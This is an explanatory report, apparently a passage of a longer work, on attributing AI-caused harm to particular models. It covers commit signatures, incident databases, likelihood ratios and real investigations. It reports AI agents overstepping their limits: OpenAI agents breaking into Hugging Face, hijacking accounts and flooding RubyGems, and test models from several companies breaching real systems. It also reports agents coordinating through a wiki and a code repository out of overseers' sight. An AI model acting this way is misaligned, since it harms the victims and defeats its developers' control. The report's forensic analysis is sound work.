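Two-source methods estimate AI's total share without saying which model supplied it. *Beyond Via* attempts the harder task for abstracts on arXiv, a public repository of research papers. Its equation has a term for human writing and one for each model:

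r(w) ≈ η₀ + η₁f₁(w)/f₀(w) + η₂f₂(w)/f₀(w) + …

Here r(w) is how often word *w* appears relative to how often it would have appeared had the pre-ChatGPT trend continued. The human share is η₀, and the models' shares are η₁, η₂ and so on. Each fraction is how often a model uses the word relative to human authors. The full version has separate terms for two prompts, because a model's word choice also depends on what people ask it to do.

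The study used 11 model versions from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families. It estimated that the share of text resembling GPT-3.5's rose after ChatGPT's release and later fell, as expected if people were moving to newer models. Individual words showed similar reversals. For example, "together" became rarer in real abstracts and then rapidly more common, probably because older and newer models use it at different rates.

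This is source apportionment by model, but each model's share is much less certain than the total. Models that write similarly can replace one another in the equation with little effect on the fit. Estimates from 126 very common words, such as "the" and "of", fluctuated more than estimates from 2,741 words, probably because the models use the very common words in similar ways. The estimated total was close to zero before ChatGPT was released, which supports the total but does not test the split between models. Testing the split would require a collection of texts written by several models in known proportions.

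### Tracing a software flaw to an AI tool

Code can carry more direct evidence than style. Programmers save their work in *commits*, each of which records a change to the program along with its author, date and a short message. Some AI coding tools sign their commits, for example by adding themselves as a co-author. This signature is a tracer that can be found without comparing code fingerprints.

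Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker that uses these signatures to link security flaws to AI tools. As Vibe Security Radar explains, the process works backwards from the repair:

1. The software collects published security advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses `git blame`, a program that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commits behind the faulty code.
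3. It checks those commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools.
4. A language model studies the fix to work out what the flaw was, then judges whether each signed commit actually introduced it.

The last step matters because an AI tool may have changed the same file without causing the flaw. It establishes only whether the tool's change created the flaw, not whether anyone exploited it or who should have caught it. A signature also identifies only the tool. It may not give the model version, and a tool such as Cursor can run models from several companies.

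For the period from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, the radar linked 78 flaws to eight tools, out of 46,831 advisories. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix that the software could trace. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* gives the totals by tool for the 35 flaws that the team had identified in March:

| Tool | Flaws in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27 |
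| GitHub Copilot | 4 |
| Devin | 2 |
| Aether | 1 |
| Cursor | 1 |

Claude Code appears most often in these figures mainly because it "always leaves a signature", the radar's founder, Hanqing Zhao, said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Copilot's inline suggestions, which appear as a programmer types, leave none. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* also attributes the prominence of Claude Code and Copilot partly to their clear signatures. The figures therefore do not show that Claude Code is the most dangerous tool.

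Zhao estimates that the true number of flaws is five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700. His example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. The team could confirm only about 20 as AI-linked because the developers had removed most of the signatures. Zhao extrapolated from projects of this kind, and OpenClaw may have a large influence on his estimate. If AI wrote the code behind most of the other 280 advisories, OpenClaw alone would account for about half of the missing cases.

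### Why signatures are uneven

Claude Code's signature is not fully dependable, because developers can remove it. Many projects now give coding tools written instructions. Among those that include rules for commit messages, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 7.4% prohibit crediting AI and 3.5% require it. The same tool can therefore leave visible traces in only some of the projects that use it.

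Estimated shares also depend on which traces researchers search for. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories and found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to late 2025 by combining several kinds of signature. Searching only the author field for Anthropic's email address found 28,154 of them (3.3%) and would have ranked Claude Code fifth among the tools instead of second.

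They then compared commits with *pull requests*, in which a developer or tool asks a project to accept a set of changes. OpenAI's Codex made more pull requests than any other tool but hardly appeared in the commit records, while Claude Code showed the opposite pattern. Traces can also vary widely within one product. Copilot's autonomous agent had signed more than 1.1 million commits, but ordinary use of Copilot often leaves only a settings file in the project.

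A few people can also dominate the totals. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) describes a scientific software project in which one maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

Studies of code credited to AI tools have found very different mixes of tools. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) searched for files whose comments credited one of four tools. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 302,579 signed commits, and *LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) collected 21,430 functions (short sections of a program) from commits that credited AI.

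| Tool credited | Files found in February 2024 | Commits, to March 2026 | C and C++ functions, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91.5% | Not studied | 1.4% |
| Claude | Not studied | 46% | 70% |
| GitHub Copilot | 7.5% | 39% | 23% |
| Others | 1% | 15% | 5% |

Part of the change is real, because Claude Code did not exist in February 2024. But the studies also counted different things. Someone who copies code from a chat window has to add the credit by hand, whereas Claude Code adds it automatically. ChatGPT's 1.4% therefore doesn't show that people had stopped using it to write code. In the C and C++ collection, a single project supplied 29% of the functions.

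### From counts to rates

Investigators can correct for unequal signing by dividing the number of flaws traced to each tool by the share of its commits that the tool signs. If Tool A signs 90% of its commits and Tool B signs 10%, then 27 flaws traced to A and three traced to B give an estimate of 30 flaws for each tool.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws traced | 27 | 3 |
| Signing rate | 90% | 10% |
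| Estimated flaws | 30 | 30 |
| Commits written | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Flaws per 100,000 commits | 10 | 30 |

Tools A and B caused the same number of flaws, although A has nine times as many in the raw count. A wrote three times as much code, so its flaw rate is a third of B's.

The corrected figure for B is much less reliable than the one for A. Chance could produce a count of three when the expected count is anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so B's total could be between roughly 6 and 88. A small error in the signing rate also affects B's figure more. If B signs 5% of its commits instead of 10%, its estimated total doubles to 60, while lowering A's rate by the same five points raises its total only from 30 to 32. A tool that never signs has a count of zero however many flaws it caused, so its total can't be estimated from signatures.

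Some flaws also never appear in a public advisory. With *s* for the signing rate and *r* for the fraction of flaws that somebody reports and that investigators can trace to a commit, the full correction is

estimated flaws = traced flaws / (s × r)

If *r* is 50% for Tool A and 25% for Tool B, the totals become 60 for Tool A and 120 for Tool B. An investigator needs three figures for each tool, and no single organisation holds them all.

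| Figure | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Signing rate | The provider knows the tool's default setting and may have logs of the commits it made. Each project knows its own rules and whether its developers remove signatures. |
| Amount of use | The provider knows the total. Outsiders can count only public, signed commits. |
| Reporting rate | Project maintainers and companies' security teams know of some unpublished flaws. Nobody knows about flaws that no one has found. |

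Even the signing rate is uncertain for the real tools. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) studied 14,300 commits found by searching for the names of AI tools and related phrases. Explicit credit to the AI appeared in 80.5% of the commits that mentioned Claude and 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot. These percentages are not signing rates, because the sample leaves out programmers who use Copilot and never mention it. If they were used as signing rates anyway, the 27 flaws traced to Claude Code and the 4 traced to Copilot in March would imply totals of about 34 and 44, reversing the order of the two tools. The calculation shows only that the order depends on a number nobody has published. Copilot caused more of that month's flaws if a flaw from Copilot is less than 15% as likely to be traced as one from Claude Code.

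Comparing signed commits only with other signed commits removes part of the problem. If a tool signs half its work, the counts of its flawed commits and its total commits both fall by half, so the ratio stays the same. In the dataset of Liu and colleagues, the share of signed commits that introduced at least one problem was 7.5% for Copilot, 9.4% for Devin, 10.9% for Cursor, 11.5% for Claude and 14.8% for Gemini. The comparison still assumes that signed work is typical of each tool's work, and Liu and colleagues caution that people may use the tools for different jobs. Most of the problems were untidy code, not security flaws. The ranking also depends on the measure, since Gemini had the highest share of commits with a problem but Claude had the most problems per commit, at 1.95 against Gemini's 1.39.

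A classifier that recognises unsigned AI code would reduce the dependence on signatures, and Georgia Tech's researchers are working on one. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has already applied a classifier to the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and to more than 7,000 code changes connected with published flaws. That classifier separates AI code from human code but does not identify which tool wrote it. The paper also evaluated detectors on a benchmark whose human examples date from 2008 to 2010, so a detector could do well partly by recognising old code, and then mistake a modern programmer's work for AI output.

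### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so a model's share of the entries depends on how readily its failures become news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four stages an incident has to pass through. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record that survives, and then the database must pick up that record.

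Differences at these four stages multiply. Suppose an incident involving a famous American chatbot has an 80% chance of passing each stage, and one involving a little-known model has a 40% chance. If each model caused 1,000 incidents, the database would contain about 410 of the chatbot's and 26 of the other model's.

The AI Incident Database shows several of these biases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, that volunteers submit only a small fraction of the cases in the news, and that nearly all the reports are in English. Attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while failures that have become routine may get less coverage. Entries about one model may therefore increase because of publicity, even if the model hasn't changed.

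Raw totals also aren't adjusted for how much people use each system. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counts 39 incidents for Tesla and 36 for Facebook in the AI Incident Database. These similar totals are weak evidence of relative risk, because Tesla's systems drive cars and Facebook's sort billions of posts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have huge numbers of users, so either could have a low rate of harm per conversation.

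The number of entries may differ from the number of failures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from three public databases. It warns that one product can generate many entries and that databases may record related events separately. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event for a journalist to report.

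When the reporting rates are unknown, an investigator can still give a range for each model's true number of incidents. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski, in which the range widens as the possible fraction of unreported incidents grows. Suppose a database lists 60 incidents for one model and 20 for another. If up to half of each model's incidents could be missing from the database, the true totals are 60 to 120 and 20 to 40, so the first model must have caused more. If up to 80% could be missing, the ranges are 60 to 300 and 20 to 100, and either model could have caused more.

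An investigator can be certain which of two models was involved in more incidents only if the ratio of their reported counts is greater than 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the largest fraction of either model's incidents that could be missing from the reports. A ratio of three is enough when ρ is 50%, but when ρ is 80% the ratio has to exceed five. To learn which model has the higher incident rate, the investigator would also need usage figures from the companies that run the models.

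## How models were identified in real investigations

Investigators who identified the model behind a real incident have mostly relied on passwords, server names and account records, and only rarely on the statistics of the model's outputs. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company had a record of thousands of the attacker's actions but could not tell which model had produced them.

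### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials (passwords and access tokens). According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an AI *agent*, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by itself. The agent had worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The company thought the software around the model came from security research. It did not know which model the agent used, or even whether the model was commercial or had public weights.

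Hugging Face's staff analysed a log of more than 17,000 events, using the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because commercial models had refused to process the attacker's commands. The company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) later put the total at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The team recovered them from logs that the agent had left on a code sandbox, according to a passage quoted by the blogger skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

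A classifier trained on code might have found regularities in those commands, but it could not have identified the right model. An unreleased model carried out most of the activity, so nobody outside OpenAI could have collected test outputs from it. Premise 1, that the sources are listed, was therefore false for every outside investigator. A closed-set classifier would have had to output some other model. An answer of GPT-5.6 would have been right about the provider and mostly wrong about the version.

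OpenAI made the connection four days after the announcement. Its technical report, published in August, gives the sequence:

- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to a test of its models' hacking abilities and saw no link to Hugging Face.
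- **20 July:** Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

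The credentials alone left some doubt, because the agents had collected some that users had accidentally published, and an unrelated attacker could have found the same ones. OpenAI wrote that the match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. An unrelated attacker would be much less likely to have also used the same storage account and left behind the name of a server inside OpenAI's research environment.

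Hugging Face knew which credentials it had lost, and OpenAI knew which ones its agents had, so each company held only part of this evidence. If the hostname was already in Hugging Face's data on 16 July, nobody there had recognised whose it was.

### Dividing the activity between two models

The matches identified OpenAI as the provider, but not the model. OpenAI identified the models from its internal records of which one had powered each agent. These showed that an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out the main sequence of actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the public version, played a smaller part. For example, one of its agents read ten protected rows of a dataset, and another copied a few rows from a private dataset.

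OpenAI described the two models' roles without giving percentages. Each model's percentage would depend on the unit counted, as it does for the scam messages. Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident with the research organisation METR, counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. An investigator could divide either those agents or the 17,600 actions between the two models. Dividing the actions would require both companies' data, because Hugging Face's log lists the actions and OpenAI's records show which model each agent used.

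How precisely the source is identified also matters. On 19 July a third model, also unreleased, took over parts of OpenAI's own systems using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says the model belongs to the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. An outsider who could identify the source only as "an OpenAI model" could not have told the two apart.

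Redwood Research's review is useful because the reviewers did not work for OpenAI, but they depended on it for evidence, which included more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They could judge whether those transcripts supported OpenAI's account, but were less able to find activity that the company had missed. OpenAI has since stopped running the research model and locked away its weights, so nobody outside the company can now measure the model's output fingerprint.

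### Earlier activity that outsiders found

In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) carried a Reuters report about similar activity in May. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Pixel Magazine's *Agentes da OpenAI sondaram a Hugging Face em maio, dizem investigadores* (2026) reported that Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne thought this fitted the agents' known behaviour.

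OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May in its August report, which describes an agent using one exposed access token to search for a file. The researchers believed the activity had gone further, according to *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社 (Cailianshe). But neither they nor OpenAI found that the probing was part of the July break-in. OpenAI's report also covers 26 May, when agents used six exposed Hugging Face tokens. OpenAI says this happened in an unrelated research project and that it has no evidence of a connection with the July break-in.

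OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face accounts on at least three occasions, but sharing a provider doesn't make these one incident. To decide whether they were, investigators would need to know which experiment each agent belonged to, and only OpenAI has those records.

Outsiders have also traced agents to OpenAI from public evidence. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, studied about 18,000 posts that agents had left on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The agents described themselves as OpenAI's, but that is weak evidence on its own because models often give the wrong answer when asked who made them.

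ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. The strength of this clue depends on how many other suspects use Azure. Suppose OpenAI's agents would certainly have run on Azure, and one in five of the other organisations capable of running such a swarm would also have used it. The evidence would then be five times as probable if OpenAI ran the swarm as if one of the others did, which is a *likelihood ratio* of five. The large number of edits does not raise this ratio, because one operator would normally run all its agents on the same service.

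The timing of the edits was stronger evidence. Computers with addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, though they returned briefly in early July. This resembles New Zealand's poultry intervention, but it is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company did, and the wiki's administrator had also been deleting the agents' pages.

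TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first would not say whether the agents were its own. OpenAI later confirmed that they were. The wiki then became a reference sample for other investigations. Reuters spoke to investigators who had found agents on more than ten other sites, often by searching for text or usernames that also appeared on the wiki. Some looked for the same obscure research questions, such as those about cancer rates in Iowa. Reuters could not verify all of the investigators' claims.

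### Packages on RubyGems

RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, received more than 2,000 unwanted packages on 11 and 12 May 2026 and closed new registrations for four days. Security companies studied the packages at the time but could not work out their purpose, and RubyGems could not tell who had written them.

Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed them to OpenAI's agents. They used several kinds of evidence:

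| Evidence | What it suggests | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, a detector of AI text, rated sample packages as 100% AI-generated | A language model wrote them | It does not separate one company's models from another's |
| Hundreds of package names contained "oai", and 15 packages listed "oai" as their author | The agents belonged to OpenAI | Anyone can choose a name |
| The agents sought many of the same files as those on the wiki | Both groups were working on related tasks | Two companies could use the same public test questions |

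Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the third kind of evidence most persuasive because OpenAI had by then admitted that the wiki agents were its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that the two groups had 49 files in common in June. Two unrelated groups of agents might both look up council meetings or company filings, but they would be unlikely to choose so many of the same files by chance.

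Kitts and colleagues did not have the agents' reasoning logs, which are internal to OpenAI, and could not establish why the agents had uploaded the packages. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved, which established who the provider was. The published evidence does not identify the model version.

The RubyGems case also shows a limit of provider records. According to 财联社, people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's employees realised their own AI was responsible only after outsiders found the activity. The records that could have identified the source existed in May, but they could not help RubyGems until someone knew to look for them.

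### Incidents during companies' own tests

When a company runs a test, it normally knows which model it is testing. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) could therefore focus on why the models acted as they did.

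Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as reported in The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) and CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In all of these cases, the tester's records showed which model was involved. A victim with only its own server logs would have started with much less evidence, as Hugging Face did.

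Third-party tests can produce incidents that involve more than one model. At the UK's AI Security Institute, agents from separate test runs used a public code repository to leave instructions for later agents. Most of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the law firm Steptoe. The institute could count the runs by model, so it didn't need to estimate each model's share from the agents' writing.

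The remaining uncertainty is about incidents nobody noticed. A company can quickly say which model it ran on a given day, but it may not know that the model reached someone else's computer.

### What account records establish

AI companies publish threat reports about customers who misuse their models. The companies rarely have to work out which model was involved, because their investigations begin with activity on their own services. Finding out who was behind the account is harder.

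Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, banned the accounts and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. Few outsiders could have attempted this estimate, because the victims saw the attacks on their systems but not the conversations in which people directed the model.

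Other companies could do little to check the account because Anthropic published few technical details. The 80–90% figure covers only the work that passed through Claude, and the group might also have used other models.

Threat reports are also a poor guide to how often attribution succeeds, because each provider writes about the cases it found on its own service. A campaign that used an open-weight model would not appear in any provider's account records.

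### Servers and programs that reveal their model

Investigators can sometimes identify a model from an attacker's files instead of a provider's. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that four groups had used Claude and DeepSeek models. It found the names in files on infrastructure that the groups had left exposed online, which it could read without the cooperation of Anthropic or DeepSeek. Before this finding, a victim might have suspected AI without being able to name a model.

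Evidence of this kind is strong for the machine it comes from, but it may miss other models the group used elsewhere. Investigators can follow up on Claude use by looking for account records, which should exist because users need access through a company that offers Claude. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, so a group could run one without dealing with any provider, and there may be no such records.

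Malicious programs can also contain the name of the model they use. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, a program that sent requests to a language model while running. The program reached the model through Hugging Face and had to specify which model to use, so its code contained the name Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The code thus identified both the model version and a service that might have records of the requests.

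When attackers run a model on their own machines, its developer has no record of their requests. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, a ransomware program designed to use gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The program was written to reach the model through Ollama, software that lets people run models on computers they control, so OpenAI's servers would have had no record of the program's prompts.

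ESET could still identify the model PromptLock used because the program specified it by name. Researchers at New York University later said they had made PromptLock as an experiment. If someone had used the same model to write scam messages and sent only the text, victims would not have had the model's name or files.

For locally run models, the decisive evidence is therefore likely to be on the user's computer, such as the downloaded weights, the program's settings or saved conversations. Police can seize the computer, and a careless attacker may expose its contents, but an ordinary victim has no access to it. Output fingerprints matter most when the computer can't be examined, although fine-tuning can make them unreliable.

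### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them not to vote. The recording became public almost immediately, but the person who had ordered it and the software used to make it were unknown.

Pindrop, a company that detects fake audio, compared the Biden robocall with samples from more than 120 voice generators. In *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (2024), it concluded with more than 99% probability that the voice came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. WIRED's *Researchers Say the Deepfake Biden Robocall Was Likely Made With Tools From AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2024) reported that ElevenLabs' own detector gave an 84% probability that the company's tools made the audio.

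This attribution relied on the model's output and worked without the provider's logs. Audio provides more data than short text does: a phone line typically carries 8,000 measurements of the sound every second, so 30 seconds of speech contain 240,000. Pindrop also had a long list of candidates, although by including "a system with similar components" it acknowledged that the list might have been missing a system similar to ElevenLabs' generator.

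Other evidence soon supported the result. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, then told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs to make the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer admitted arranging the call.

The audio analysis identified the provider, but it could not have identified either man. Account records and witnesses connected the provider's product to people. State investigators separately used phone records to find the companies that had carried the call.

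### How often outputs decided the matter

The robocall is the only one of these cases in which statistical analysis of the outputs pointed to a particular provider before other evidence did.

| Case | What output statistics contributed | What settled the source | Who held that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Nothing reported | Matching credentials, storage account and hostname, then records of which model ran | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
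| German wiki | Nothing decisive | OpenAI's confirmation | OpenAI |
| RubyGems | Showed that AI wrote the packages | Names and shared files, then OpenAI's confirmation | The public, then OpenAI |
| Companies' own tests | Not needed | Records of the tests | The testers |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Not needed | Accounts and conversations | Anthropic |
| Four groups using Claude and DeepSeek | Nothing reported | Exposed infrastructure | The groups, then CrowdStrike |
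| LAMEHUG and PromptLock | Not needed | The model's name in the code | Anyone with a copy of the program |
| Biden robocall | Pointed to ElevenLabs | Audio analysis, supported by the account and a witness | Pindrop, then ElevenLabs and Carpenter |

The table's one fingerprint case in eight rows can't be used to estimate how often fingerprints work, because investigators publish cases they have solved, and they solve the ones with convenient evidence. For example, the table has no row for a scam network that ran an open-weight model privately and left only messages. This is the same problem as an unfair sample of outputs (premise 5), except that whole investigations are missing.

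The cases suggest that investigators should look first for names, credentials and addresses. Output statistics can then help them decide which provider to approach, or connect messages that share no other trace.

Even exact matches need checking, because people can copy a name and several attackers can use one stolen password. The attribution to OpenAI was convincing because three matches supported it and the company then found records of the same actions. For RubyGems, the "oai" names became much stronger evidence once the shared files supported the same attribution.

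### Access to logs and duties to report

In most of these cases, a company held the best evidence and could choose whether to share it. Laws now require some companies to keep records or report incidents, though several of the most relevant requirements had not taken effect by December 2026.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, which companies must normally keep for at least six months, and reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Delayed until 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
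| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Developers must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay | In force since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
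| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models must report safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's logging rule would help little in tracing the 400 scam messages, even after it takes effect. It covers systems for uses such as recruitment, credit decisions and policing, which usually excludes general chatbots. It also requires logging of events relevant to monitoring a system's risks, so a compliant log need not contain every output.

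Reporting duties also have gaps. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers some deception of the developer. The law may therefore not require a report of a break-in that injures nobody. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and it is debatable how far they cover a research model that a company never meant to release.

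Even when a company must report an incident, it reports to a government office. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act gives victims a general right to search the developer's logs. Hugging Face learned the source within days because OpenAI contacted it, but RubyGems waited four months.

Victims in the United States can seek records by suing. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the documents and data that one side must give the other. Steptoe argues that notes written by AI agents could have legal consequences. Suing works best when the victim already has a suspect. RubyGems could hardly have demanded OpenAI's logs in May, when it did not know that OpenAI was involved.

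Records also have to survive until someone asks for them. 财联社 reports that fifteen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face break-in. Such a request can't recover logs that a company deleted before anyone connected the company to an incident.

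## From a matching source to the cause of harm

OpenAI's confirmation settled two of the cases above. Without such confirmation, an investigator who matches a message to a model has to judge how likely the match is to be correct. Even a correct match wouldn't establish that the model caused the harm, which is what premise 6 assumes.

### What a match is worth

Suppose a classifier gives the label "Model A" to 95% of Model A's messages and to 2% of messages from other sources. The *likelihood ratio* compares these two rates:

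LR = P(label | Model A wrote it) / P(label | something else wrote it) = 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5

The label is therefore 47.5 times as probable if Model A wrote the message as if something else did. To find the probability that Model A wrote it, the investigator also needs the *base rate*, the share of such messages that Model A writes. If that is 1%, Model A wrote 100 out of 10,000 messages. The label goes to 95 of those and to 198 of the other 9,900. Model A therefore wrote 95 of the 293 labelled messages, so the match raises the probability from 1% to 32%, and something else probably wrote the message.

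The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the match = odds before × LR = (1/99) × 47.5 = 0.48

| Model A's share of such messages | Probability that it wrote a matching one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 30% | 95% |

An estimate of each model's share can supply the base rate for judging a match. If Model A wrote about 30% of the 400 scam messages, a match between Model A and any one of them is strong evidence that Model A wrote it, though the same match on a message from an unknown campaign could be weak evidence.

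If only 2% of other messages would match, it is a mistake to conclude that the probability that Model A wrote this one is 98%. Lawyers call this the *prosecutor's fallacy*. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, tells them to report how much more probable the findings are under one account than the other. The court then decides which account is true, using the rest of the evidence.

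The ratio also depends on the alternative. If the classifier labels 60% of messages from a close relative of Model A as "Model A", the ratio is only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. The guidance warns that an alternative which merely denies the accusation, such as "something else wrote it", may tend to give the highest ratio, and asks experts to state this limitation. It would make sense for a provider disputing an attribution to propose the most similar model it can find as the alternative.

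### Combining clues

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the clues are independent, meaning that under either account one clue makes the other no more or less likely. The general rule is

LR(both clues) = LR(first clue) × LR(second clue, given the first)

Suppose a second classifier, with the same error rates, also labels the message "Model A". If the two classifiers' errors were independent, their factors of 47.5 would multiply to 2,256 and raise the probability from 1% to 96%. But classifiers that learned from the same sample texts probably make the same mistakes. If the second agrees with 98% of the first's correct matches and 90% of its wrong ones, it multiplies the odds by only 0.98 / 0.90, or 1.09, and the probability rises from 32% with the first classifier alone to 34% with both.

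A different kind of clue can add much more. Suppose the message also came from a cloud service that Model A's operator uses, and this clue has a likelihood ratio of five, like the Azure clue on the German wiki. Because the choice of cloud service has little to do with writing style, the investigator can multiply the odds by five, which raises the probability to 71%.

Matches on several messages from one account may not be independent evidence. If the scammers filled in a template, ten messages may repeat a single misleading phrase, and ten matches are then little stronger evidence than one. The Forensic Science Regulator calls the error of treating such matches as independent "double-counting". It also asks experts to make clear when findings contradict each other, as when a classifier attributes a text to a provider whose watermark should be in it but isn't.

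### What forensic guidance asks of error rates

The 2% false-match rate matters more than the 95%, and it is harder to measure. The guidance requires validated methods and recommends proficiency tests with answers known to the organisers. The tests should resemble real casework and, where possible, the experts shouldn't know they are being tested. A false-match rate measured on long, unedited essays would not be relevant to scam messages, so those tests should use short, edited texts, including some from models that were not in the classifier's training data.

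Small tests leave a wide margin of error. If the 2% came from four errors in 200 test messages, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.55% and 5%. The likelihood ratio could then be between 19 and 173, and the probability that Model A wrote the message could be between 16% and 64%.

Forensic scientists disagree about what to do when data are scarce. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that experts should calculate the ratio from data, report its precision, and not rely on personal probabilities. The Regulator's guidance is less strict. With good data, the expert gives a number to two significant figures (48 in this case), and with limited data, only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". An expert with no structured data may rely on experience, but must say so and use only words. The paper's stricter rule seems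 better for language models, because experience with last year's models may be of little use with this year's.

### Producing, contributing and being necessary

Suppose the evidence is now overwhelming that Model B wrote to the nine people who sent money. An investigator could mean three things by saying that Model B was responsible:

- **It produced the messages.** This would be true even if they had gone straight to a spam folder.
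- **It contributed to the losses.** The messages were part of what led people to pay.
- **It was necessary.** Without Model B, the losses would not have happened.

Epidemiologists have a framework for each of the last two. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman described a *sufficient cause* as a set of conditions that together inevitably produce an effect, and called each condition in the set a *component cause*. For one victim the set might include a convincing message, a phone call, a working bank account and a moment of inattention. The *counterfactual* approach compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. According to *Unraveling Causality*, the counterfactual framework addresses "what if?" and Rothman's addresses "why does it happen?"

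The two can lead to different answers. If the scammers had a second model ready, Model B's messages still helped persuade the victims, but Model B may not have been necessary for the harm.

### When another model would have given the same help

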